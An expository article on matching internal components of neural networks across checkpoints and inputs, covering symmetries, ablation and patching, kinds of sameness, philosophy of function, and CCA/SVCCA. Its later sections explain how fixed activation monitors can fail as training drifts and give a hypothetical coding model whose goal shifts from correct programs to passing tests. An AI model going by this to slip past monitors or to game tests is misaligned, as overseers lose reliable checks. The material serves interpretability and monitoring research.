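# Identifying the same internal component of a neural network across training checkpoints and inputs

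## What there is to match inside a network, and why labels are not enough

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during this training and during fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a general model into, for example, a chat assistant. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, often compare checkpoints and may conclude that some part of a network kept its function through training. They also compare input regimes, meaning classes of inputs such as one language or one task, and may conclude that a part does the same job in English and in French.

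Both conclusions depend on an earlier decision about which part of one checkpoint corresponds to which part of another, or about what counts as the same job on different inputs. Researchers can easily make that decision without noticing, because the parts of a network are numbered and comparing part 6 with part 6 looks natural.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers, and update that list in a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all earlier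 layers.

A layer has two halves. The first contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to each of the tokens before it, then copies a weighted mixture of information from them. The matrix product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the weights, and $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The second half contains neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies the result by its outgoing weights and adds it to the stream. GPT-2 Small, a language model often used in experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, and its stream holds 768 numbers per token.

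A single neuron or head is a unit, and its label is its position, such as "layer 4, head 6". The values that a network computes on a particular input are its activations. The activations of the stream at one token form a vector with 768 dimensions, and those of the neurons in one layer form a vector with 3,072. A direction is a vector in either of these spaces. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction of length one is a single number, the amount of that direction in the activation. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. A component is any part that someone makes a claim about, whether a unit, a direction, a subspace or a group of these.

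### Why one neuron often serves several concepts

Early work on network internals treated the neuron as the natural unit of study, but the results were confusing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads have the same problem, and concludes that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts.

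The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the smallest case, two concepts share one dimension. Suppose the first raises the activation and the second lowers it, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. If the first concept has strength 3 and the second is absent, then $h = 3$. Reading the first with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ correctly gives 3 and 0. If both are present with strengths 3 and 2, then $h = 1$, and the readings are 1 and 0 instead of 3 and 2. This error is called interference, and it is small on average if the concepts rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as two such concepts become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variance, while no linear readout recovers more than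 half of it for both.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that they also arise when concepts have perfectly separate directions, if those directions are at an angle to the neuron axes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues for another cause: a neuron that responds to both river banks and lending banks may simply detect the written word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition as one of the field's hypotheses.

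The neuron may be the wrong thing to track when matching components. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary, and each direction in it, together with the inputs on which it is active, is called a feature.

### What ablation and patching measure

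Researchers intervene on a component to learn what it contributes, because knowing when it is active is not enough. In ablation, they remove the component's activation and measure how the output changes. In patching, they replace the activation with one from another run.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives the usual recipe for patching. Take a clean input, "The capital of France is", and a corrupted one, "The capital of Italy is". Choose a metric $M$, such as the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Run the network on both inputs and store the activations. Then run it on the Italian sentence again, but give one component the activation it had on the French sentence. The effect of the component is

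$$M(a \leftarrow a^{\text{clean}}) - M(a^{\text{corrupt}}).$$

If the metric is −4 on the Italian sentence and 1 after the swap, the effect is 5. A swap in this direction tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Moving a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, makes the same distinction. Researchers use both tests to find circuits, which are small subgraphs of components that can reproduce the network's behaviour on a task.

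These numbers depend on which value replaces the component's activation. Zero is a common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero has no special meaning to most components. Alternatives include the component's average activation and its activation on another input. A large effect can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching a subspace can change the output through a normally dormant pathway rather than the one that carries the information of interest.

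### Why "layer 4, head 6" does not settle identity

The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Consider a layer with incoming weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, a function $\sigma$ that acts on each neuron separately, and outgoing weights $W_2$ and biases $b_2$. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) show in *Interfaces and Modules* that the network computes the same function if we replace $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$, and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$.

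The output stays the same because reordering before $\sigma$ has the same result as reordering after it, and because $P^\top P$ is the identity:

$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Two neurons are enough to see what follows. Leave out the biases, use ReLU, and set

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

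On the input $(4, 1)$, neuron 1 computes $4 - 1 = 3$ and neuron 2 computes $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the output is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 11$. Swapping the neurons exchanges the rows of $W_1$, turns $W_2$ into $(1, 3)$, and makes the activations $(2, 3)$. The output is still 11, and the swap doesn't change the output on any other input either. But ablating "neuron 1" to zero lowers the output from 11 to 2 in the original network and to 9 in the swapped copy. Someone who compared the two by label would conclude that neuron 1 had changed function, when only the order of the neurons had changed.

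A layer with $n$ neurons allows $n!$ such relabellings, and the counts for different layers multiply. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Small, $n!$ has more than 9,000 digits. Heads can also be reordered if all four of a head's matrices move together. Twelve heads have 479,001,600 possible orders, and the label "head 6" only gives a position in one of them.

ReLU adds a second freedom, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. In the example, multiplying the incoming weights of neuron 1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises its activation from 3 to 30 but leaves its contribution to the output at 9. Neurons therefore can't be compared across networks by activation size alone. Kozyra and Bronstein show that smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which many transformers use in place of ReLU, do not permit this rescaling.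 An attention head has more freedom, since only the two matrix products matter and any invertible change of coordinates between the matrices of a product leaves the head's behaviour intact. It makes sense to compare the products across networks, but not the individual rows of $W_Q$.

We can also rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the network computes, because no function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. If we apply a rotation $R$ to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and the inverse $R^\top$ to the input of every matrix that reads from it, the two cancel. The direction $(1, 0)$ in one network may then appear as $(0, 1)$ in an equivalent one. The cosine similarity of these directions, a standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is zero, although they carry the same information to corresponding matrices.

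This freedom is only partial. All layers share the stream, so the same rotation must apply to all of them. Stretching is generally ruled out, because transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. The rotation symmetry is exact with RMSNorm, which only divides by the vector's size. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the symmetry by moving that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

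Training does not treat all rotations alike. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a trained model and found that its loss changed by less than the difference between random seeds. Yet in their unrotated 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. They suspected Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates that store the weights. In a follow-up on a 12-million-parameter model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, the favoured coordinates did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam, which supports their suspicion. Even under Adam, coordinate 200 of one run need not correspond to coordinate 200 of another, because Adam applies the same rule to every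 coordinate.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, review a proof that two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on at the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have other symmetries. These theorems apply to networks that compute exactly the same function, which two separately trained models almost never do, so even the best relabelling may not be correct.

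The labelled unit may also not be a functional unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences for which theory specifies the correct computation. That computation determined only the combined contribution of the heads. Some heads specialised, some jointly performed one function, and some contributed to several functions at once. In such a network, a search for the counterpart of a single head can fail even though the computation as a whole has a counterpart.

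### Four comparisons

How far a label can be trusted depends on what we are comparing.

Within one training run, each step changes the weights in place and never reorders them. Head 6 at step 10,000 therefore descends from head 6 at step 1,000, and the axes of the residual stream carry over too. But a head's function can change during training, and the direction that represents a concept may change too.

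Starting from the same weights is weaker evidence that two networks' labels match than belonging to the same training run. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reviews experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the data in a different random order for each, and measured whether the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. For standard vision models, the loss did not rise once the copies had shared an early stretch of training. If copies separate before that point, it is a hypothesis to test that the same label refers to the same component in both.

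**A model before and after fine-tuning.** The new model inherits the old one's weights, so labels carry over too. Researchers routinely subtract one model's weights from the other's, entry by entry, and Crisostomi treats interference between tasks, not alignment, as the main obstacle to merging models that share a base. Researchers still need evidence that an inherited component does what it did before. Unchanged weights would not prove this, because changes in earlier layers alter the component's inputs.

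Parts that fine-tuning adds can't always be matched by index. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the original matrix unchanged and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Only the product affects the output, so the third row of $A$ in one adapter has no particular relation to the third row of $A$ in another.

When two runs start from different random seeds, the labels of neurons and heads don't help match components between them. If one run ends with a useful neuron at position 17, an equally likely reordering of its initial weights would have put that neuron at position 2,000 after the same training. Layer numbers are still of some use, because layers act in sequence and generally can't be swapped, but two runs may not do the same work at the same depth. Any further correspondence has to come from a matching procedure, such as an algorithm that searches for a permutation. Permutations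 may not be enough. Theus and colleagues found low-loss paths between independently trained GPT-2 models only after they also allowed rotations of the residual stream.

When one model runs on two input regimes, the weights are identical, so there is no doubt about which neuron or direction we mean. But the component may do a different job in each regime. A polysemantic neuron might represent one concept in legal text and another in computer code, and a head's attention pattern depends on the input by design. To show that the job is the same, we have to measure what the component does in each regime, and the measurement can itself introduce a difference. For example, if an ablation replaces an activation with its average within each regime, the two experiments use different baselines, and an apparent change in the component's importance may come from that difference.

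## Deciding what kind of sameness a stability claim needs

Researchers can't tell from labels whether a component stayed the same, so they have to compare the components themselves. Because two components can be alike in one respect and different in another, the result can depend on which respect a method tests.

| Kind of sameness | Two components have it if | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | they have the same position in the architecture | none, the label gives it |
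| Same response | they are active on the same inputs to the same degree | comparison of activations on shared inputs |
| Same direction | they point the same way in activation space | cosine similarity |
| Same information | a decoder can recover the same facts about the input from both | accuracy of a probe |
| Same effect | intervening on either changes the output in the same way | ablation or patching |
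| Same role | they take the same inputs from, and pass the same results to, corresponding parts of the same algorithm | interventions on the links between components |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the input, such as its topic, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, they call the fact decodable.

Some of these kinds of sameness imply others. Two components with exactly the same response on every input also carry the same information, because any decoder that works on one will work on the other. But most of the implications one might expect don't hold, even in very small networks.

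### Why one kind does not guarantee another

A neuron can keep its place in a network but respond to different inputs after further training. For example, if a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and its incoming weights change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, it now responds to $x_2$. A neuron can also keep the same response but affect the output differently. If the incoming weights stay at $(1, 0)$ and the outgoing weight changes from 1 to −1, the neuron's activation on every input is unchanged, but ablating it now raises the output instead of lowering it.

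The same direction can carry different concepts at different checkpoints. For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions has activation $(s, t)$ at one checkpoint and $(t, s)$ at a later one, where $s$ measures sentiment and $t$ measures topic. The direction $(1, 0)$ then carries sentiment at first and topic afterwards. Different directions can also carry the same concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and that probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions for it, each a valid but partial reading.

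Information can also be present without affecting the network's prediction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the network's last internal state be $R = Z$. The network gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of $Z - 2$, which is either −2 or −1. It therefore always predicts class 0, although $R$ contains the answer. If we replace the 2 with 0.5, the second score becomes −0.5 or 0.5 and the network is always right. $R$ carries identical information in both versions, but changing it from 0 to 1 alters the prediction only in the second. The same change raises the score of class 1 by 1 in both versions, so whether $R$ has the "same effect" also depends on whether we measure the score or the prediction.

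Trained networks show the same gap. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's level of expertise was most decodable at layer 8 of a language model, but interventions at that layer had no effect on the output. Interventions began to affect it only near layer 36. The experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for two-layer transformers that process nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, but ablating the subspace that the probe relied on had almost no effect. Blocking only the attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse.

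Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for mismatches between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. The model has one token for each image patch and a summary token that it uses to produce the answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the count from a shape's token with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that token no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet patching one shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image could change the answer from 1 to 2.

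The middle-layer result is weaker evidence than the final-layer one. A patched activation can push the answer towards the count in its source image only if it carries some information about that image. So the information was present in some form, even though the linear probe recovered little of it. The information may also have been imprecise, since in one image with four shapes, no patch that Huang and Chang tried restored the full count.

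Two components can also have the same effect on the output but play different roles. Suppose a network computes $a = x_1 + x_2$, then $b = 3a$, and outputs $b$. On the input $(2, 1)$, $a$ is 3 and the output is 9. Patching in the value of $a$ from a run on $(4, 1)$ changes the output to $3 \times 5 = 15$, and so does patching in $b$ from that run. Ablating either one to zero makes the output 0. The components have the same effect on the output in these tests, although one adds and the other multiplies. We can distinguish them by checking how they affect each other, since patching $a$ changes $b$ but patching $b$ does not change $a$.

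Two components with the same role may be in different places, as when we swap two neurons along with their weights. They may also have different effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Rushing and Nanda's finding that when they ablated attention heads, later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied across inputs. If training strengthens this compensation, ablating a head will do less damage than before, even though the head itself works exactly as it did.

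### Trott's five axes and the case for function alone

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the question of what it means for two different models to have the same circuit. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because no two brains are identical, and they compare cells by their gene expression, connections, timing and apparent function. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for language models:

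- **Functional:** components in each model meet the same functional definition, wherever they are.
- **Developmental:** they emerge at similar points in training, for example after 2 billion tokens.
- **Positional:** they occur at a similar depth, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative ones (halfway through the network). A head's number within its layer does not count.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
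- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of weight space or form similar geometric patterns.

Induction heads do well on most of these axes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. It depends on a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before. According to Trott, researchers have found that induction heads occur at similar relative depths in models of many sizes and develop similarly during training, and the link to the previous-token head is part of their definition.

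Three of the axes correspond roughly to kinds of sameness in the table. Position is place without the arbitrary head number, relations are a large part of role, and configuration includes direction. The developmental axis has no counterpart, because it concerns when a component formed. It is useful for comparing separate runs but is of little use for comparing two checkpoints of one run, because they share a history.

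Function is harder to classify. Trott's later summary, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways, which is "same effect". But Trott's own experiment on previous-token heads measured only where the heads attend, which is closer to "same response". The paper describes such evidence as necessary but not sufficient for establishing function.

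Trott concedes much of the objection that the functional axis is enough to establish that two circuits are the same. Different systems often reach the same goal in different ways, so function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. But Trott replies that the other axes add information. For example, they can show that two circuits do the same job but appear at different times, which is especially useful if another difference between the models explains the delay. Agreement on several axes also gives more confidence that a match is real.

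This reply defends the other axes as useful evidence, but the more basic problem with the objection is that "function" has several meanings. If it means effect on the output, the adding and multiplying steps above have the same function, so having the same function is not enough to support a claim about method. If it means everything a component takes in and passes on, having the same function is enough, but only because this meaning includes the relational axis.

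Biologists have had to separate similar meanings of "function". Brigandt and Griffiths, in *The Importance of Homology for Biology and Philosophy*, describe Alan Love's distinction between a trait's mere activity, its causal role in a larger system, and its contribution to the viability of the whole organism. These resemble response, role and effect. Biologists also use "function" in a fourth sense, to mean the purpose for which natural selection shaped the trait.

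### Roles, what fills them, and descent

Philosophers of mind have argued about a related question since the 1960s. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's role makes it the kind of state it is. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, for example, and pain tends to cause anxiety and wincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) separates two versions of the view. Role functionalists identify pain with the property of being in some state that plays this role. Realizer functionalists identify it with the state that plays the role, which in humans might be the firing of certain nerve fibres.

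Claims about networks have the same ambiguity. "The refusal mechanism" may mean the function of making the model refuse, whichever component performs it, or the specific component that performs it now. If training moves this function from one attention head to another, the mechanism has survived in the first sense but been replaced in the second.

Multiple realisability is the idea that different things can fill the same role. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that humans and octopuses can both feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. Ronald Endicott's version is the closest to checkpoints because it concerns a single system over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he pointed out that different neural structures in one brain can support the same psychological function after damage, during development or as tasks change. Critics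 reply that the recovered function is usually worse than the original, so it may not be the same function. The same doubt arises when a new attention head takes over a job and does it less accurately.

Lawrence Shapiro raised a more general difficulty for the claim that different mechanisms can realise the same role. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because colour makes no difference to pulling corks. If two devices differ in the properties that matter for the job, he argued, they have so little in common that any generalisation covering both is "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale added that believers in multiple realisability often describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it easy to find one role with many realisers. Anyone who claims that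 a role persisted while the mechanism realising it changed should therefore say how finely they describe each.

Biologists use a different standard, based on descent. As Brigandt and Griffiths recount, the anatomist Richard Owen used the word homologue in 1843 for an organ that different animals share, even if its shape and function vary between them. Human arms, bat wings and whale fins are homologous, and modern biologists explain this by common ancestry. Biologists traditionally contrast homology with analogy, which Brigandt's *Homology* describes as the presence of similar traits that need not come from a common ancestor. Vertebrate and insect eyes, for example, serve the same function but did not evolve from a common ancestral eye.

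In *Homology thinking*, Ereshefsky (2012) quotes the biologist Günter Wagner, who takes sameness in this sense to mean "historical continuity" rather than similar structure or function. The hind wings of mosquitoes have become club-shaped sense organs, but they are still hind wings. In much the same way, a unit that keeps its position during a single training run is homologous to its earlier self, whatever it now does. A head that takes over another head's job is only analogous to it. Descent alone guarantees sameness of place but none of the other kinds of sameness, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

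Homology at one level does not require homology at another. Ereshefsky's example is the digits of four-limbed animals. In most species the digits separate because the cells between them die, but in newts and salamanders they separate by growing at different rates. Biologists still treat the digits as homologous, even though the processes that form them are not. By the same reasoning, a circuit can persist while the heads within it change.

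### Monitors and ablations

Some developers attach a monitor to a model to warn of dangerous inputs or plans. A simple monitor is a probe with fixed weights $w$ and a threshold $\tau$. It raises an alarm when $w \cdot h(x) > \tau$, where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$. If $h'(x)$ is the activation at a later checkpoint, the monitor raises the same alarms when $w \cdot h(x)$ and $w \cdot h'(x)$ fall on the same side of $\tau$ for every input in use. The claim that the monitor still works therefore requires the direction $w$ to have the same response at both checkpoints, or one close enough to leave the alarms unchanged.

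Take $w = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 1$, with an activation of $(2, 0)$ on dangerous inputs and $(0, 0)$ on harmless ones. If dangerous inputs later produce $(0, 2)$, the information is intact and a retrained monitor would work perfectly, but the old one computes 0 and misses them all. If they produce $(0.8, 0)$, the concept keeps its old direction, but the monitor still misses them because 0.8 is below $\tau$. If training adds 1.5 to the first coordinate on every input, the monitor flags every input, including the harmless ones.

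Joshi and colleagues list how much sameness various tasks require. For binary classification, they accept any affine change of the activations that keeps the two classes linearly separable. This standard is enough for someone who can train a new classifier at each checkpoint, but not for someone who keeps the old one.

The monitor only reads activations, so the component does not need to keep the same effect or role. But if operators use the alarm to predict what the model will do, the fact it detects must also stay connected to the model's behaviour.

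The claim that ablating a component will still remove a behaviour is about the component's effect on that behaviour. Suppose the behaviour's strength is $\max(p, q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the activations of two components. At the first checkpoint, $p = 5$ and $q = 0$ on the relevant inputs, so ablating the first component removes the behaviour. If training later raises $q$ to 5, the first component still responds to inputs in the same way and carries the same information, but ablating it leaves the behaviour at full strength.

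A patching experiment can miss this change. In a run where both activations are 0, patching in $p = 5$ restores the behaviour at either checkpoint. This experiment tests only sufficiency, and as Joshi and colleagues explain, other pathways may be sufficient too. The claim about ablation needs evidence of necessity.

Ablating $p$ and $q$ together would reveal the backup. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment in mice, in which Li and colleagues silenced a brain area that prepares movements. The preparatory activity recovered quickly when they briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move.

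Location matters for this claim, unlike most others, because an ablation has a specific target. If a different head now performs the function, ablating the original head will not disrupt that function. The claim therefore requires the same effect at the same location or along the same direction.

Deleting a part and then continuing to train the model is a separate case. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that two checkpoints can match in loss, weight size and representation geometry but still change differently with further training. Training may therefore restore a behaviour after an ablation at one checkpoint but not at another.

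### The same method

Correct answers are weak evidence that a model still solves a task by the same method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six methods by hand. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each method into a transformer and generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy which method a model used.

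The claim needs sameness of role for every step of the method at once. A component's role is defined by its relations to other parts of the algorithm, so we can't check it without identifying those parts too. Functionalists have a standard device for this, taken from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They replace every name in a theory with a variable and state that there are things that stand in the described relations. For induction, the statement would be that there are components $x$ and $y$ such that $x$ passes information about each token to the next position, and $y$ uses that information to find and copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence. Two checkpoints share the method if the statement is true of both. The components that serve as $x$ and $y$ may differ, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits keep their algorithm through training while their components change.

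Sun and Toneva also tried to detect a shared method without describing it. Their procedure alters parts of a model that do not contribute to the task, creating variants that use the same method, and then compares internal representations. The score for two models is near 0 if a model's representations are consistently closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, and near 1 if neither is consistently closer. Pairs of different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while sorting paired with counting scored 0.01. Whether two sorting models use "the same method" thus depends on how finely we describe methods, as in the dispute over multiple realisability. The procedure also requires knowing in advance which parts do not matter, so errors in finding the circuit affect the score.

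### The same goal

Suppose a coding model contains a component that scores candidate programs, and the model submits the program with the highest score. At one checkpoint, the component scores a program 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. At a later checkpoint, it scores a program 1 if it passes the available tests and 0 if not. The goal has changed from writing correct programs to passing tests.

On ordinary tasks the tests are reliable, so $C = T$ for every candidate. The component then has the same response at both checkpoints. If the rest of the model is unchanged, ablating the component or patching it with activations from other ordinary tasks also has the same effect at both. No amount of this data can separate the two goals. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that we can't test whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic unless we see cases where one changes without the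 other.

A faulty test provides such a case. Program A is correct but fails, so $C = 1$ and $T = 0$. Program B is wrong but passes, so $C = 0$ and $T = 1$. If we patch the component's activation on A into the run on B, B's score rises from 0 to 1 at the first checkpoint and falls from 1 to 0 at the second. A claim of same effect must therefore hold on inputs where the goal and its usual proxies differ. Testing one proxy is rarely enough. If program A also looks correct to a reviewer, this experiment can't distinguish correctness from the appearance of correctness. Distinguishing them requires a program for which the two differ.

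Watching which program the model submits would be weaker evidence than the intervention. The later model might have the same goal but submit B because it wrongly represents B as correct. Functionalists raised the same problem against behaviourism. For example, a person who believes it will rain may leave the umbrella at home because they enjoy getting wet. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires, so a test of the goal has to hold the model's information about the programs fixed.

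A claim that a model's goal is stable does not require the component to stay in the same place. If training moves the scoring from layer 10 to layer 12, along with all its connections, the model still gives each program the same score and makes the same choice, including on tasks with faulty tests, so there is no reason to say that its goal has changed. The move does affect claims about monitors and ablations, because anyone who monitors or edits the component in layer 10 will now have the wrong part.

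### The boundary between goal, world model and planner

Some claims are about how a network divides its work. Suppose some units predict the results of actions (the world model), others score those results (the goal), and the rest search for an action with a high score (the planner). The claim that the boundaries between these sets have not moved means that each set still contains the same units. Every set can keep its job even if its membership changes.

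An example with three units shows this for the world model and the goal. At the first checkpoint, on some input, their activations are 1, 1 and 4. The prediction is the sum of units 1 and 2, which is 2, and the score is unit 3, which is 4. At a later checkpoint, the activations on the same input are 2, 1 and 3. The prediction is unit 1 alone, which is still 2, and the score is the sum of units 2 and 3, which is still 4. If we identify the units behind each output separately at each checkpoint and test what they do, nothing seems to have changed. But ablating unit 2 lowers the prediction at the first checkpoint and the score at the second. A developer who relies on the old list and retrains units 1 and 2 at the later checkpoint to correct the model's predictions would also change its goal.

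The boundary claim requires each set to keep both the same members and the same role. If units 1 and 2 exchanged roles with unit 3, the division into {1, 2} and {3} would be unchanged, but the world model would be where the goal used to be.

The boundary claim is stricter than the usual standard in biology. Ereshefsky reports that Wagner and Misof allow a developmental module to remain the same module while its constituents vary, which the boundary claim rules out. The claim also requires recognising individual units at both checkpoints, and units can be recognised by their positions only within one training run.

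Someone also has to decide where each set ends. In *On the hodological criterion for homology*, Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015) argue that establishing a trait's homology includes deciding the trait's boundaries, and that different criteria often conflict. For example, the connections of one large region of the bird brain suggested that it corresponds to layers of the mammalian cortex, while early studies of gene expression suggested that it corresponds to structures around the amygdala. Faunes and colleagues prefer connections as the criterion for whole brain structures because they define such a structure by its relations to the rest of the nervous system.

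In a network, a researcher might assign a unit to the goal if ablating it changes the scores by more than some threshold. Units near the threshold could then switch sets because of measurement noise. The overlap between the old and new sets, counted as shared members divided by all members of either, is 1/2 for the world model in the example, which went from {1, 2} to {1}. That overlap is evidence of a moved boundary only if repeating the procedure on a single checkpoint gives a clearly higher one. If a unit takes part in both prediction and scoring, as a polysemantic neuron might, it doesn't fit in either set alone, and the claim has to be about directions or about how much each unit contributes to prediction and to scoring.

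## Comparing whole layers and subspaces

Researchers can compare whole layers without matching individual units. They run two checkpoints on the same $n$ inputs and store a layer's activations from each in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit. They centre each column by subtracting its average, then compute a single number for how similar the matrices are. The layers can have different numbers of units because only the inputs have to correspond.

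The number depends heavily on which differences the measure ignores. Two examples with four inputs show how heavily. Define three patterns of response to the four inputs:

$$u = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad v = (1, -1, 1, -1), \qquad w = (1, -1, -1, 1).$$

Each pattern averages zero, and no two of them are correlated.

In the rotation example, the earlier checkpoint has two units with responses $u$ and $v$. The later one has units with responses $(u+v)/\sqrt2 = (\sqrt2, 0, 0, -\sqrt2)$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2 = (0, \sqrt2, -\sqrt2, 0)$. The correlation between any old unit and any new one is 0.71 in absolute value, so no unit has a close counterpart.

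In the replacement example, the earlier checkpoint has units $10u$ and $v$, and the later one has $10u$ and $w$. The large unit is unchanged, but training has replaced the small unit $v$ with $w$, which is uncorrelated with $v$.

### CCA and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that are most correlated with each other. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. CCA then repeats the search to get $\rho_2, \dots, \rho_p$, where $p$ is the number of units in the smaller layer, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same layer. The score is the average of the $\rho_i$ or of their squares.

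In the rotation example, both correlations are 1 because weighted sums of the new units reproduce $u$ and $v$ exactly. In the replacement example, the correlations are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.5.

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that this property is appealing because the next layer's weight matrix can absorb the inverse transformation, leaving the network's function unchanged. But the paper also proves that no measure with this property can distinguish two layers that each have at least as many linearly independent units as there are inputs. With four inputs and centred responses, three units are enough. Weighted sums of $u$, $v$ and $w$ produce every possible centred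 response, so CCA gives a perfect score to any two layers that each have three linearly independent units. For the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small, the same can happen with up to 3,073 inputs.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced SVCCA, which adds a step before CCA. It finds each layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and keeps only as many of the first ones as it needs to account for 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues regarded many of the discarded directions as noise. The score is the average of the correlations that CCA then finds.

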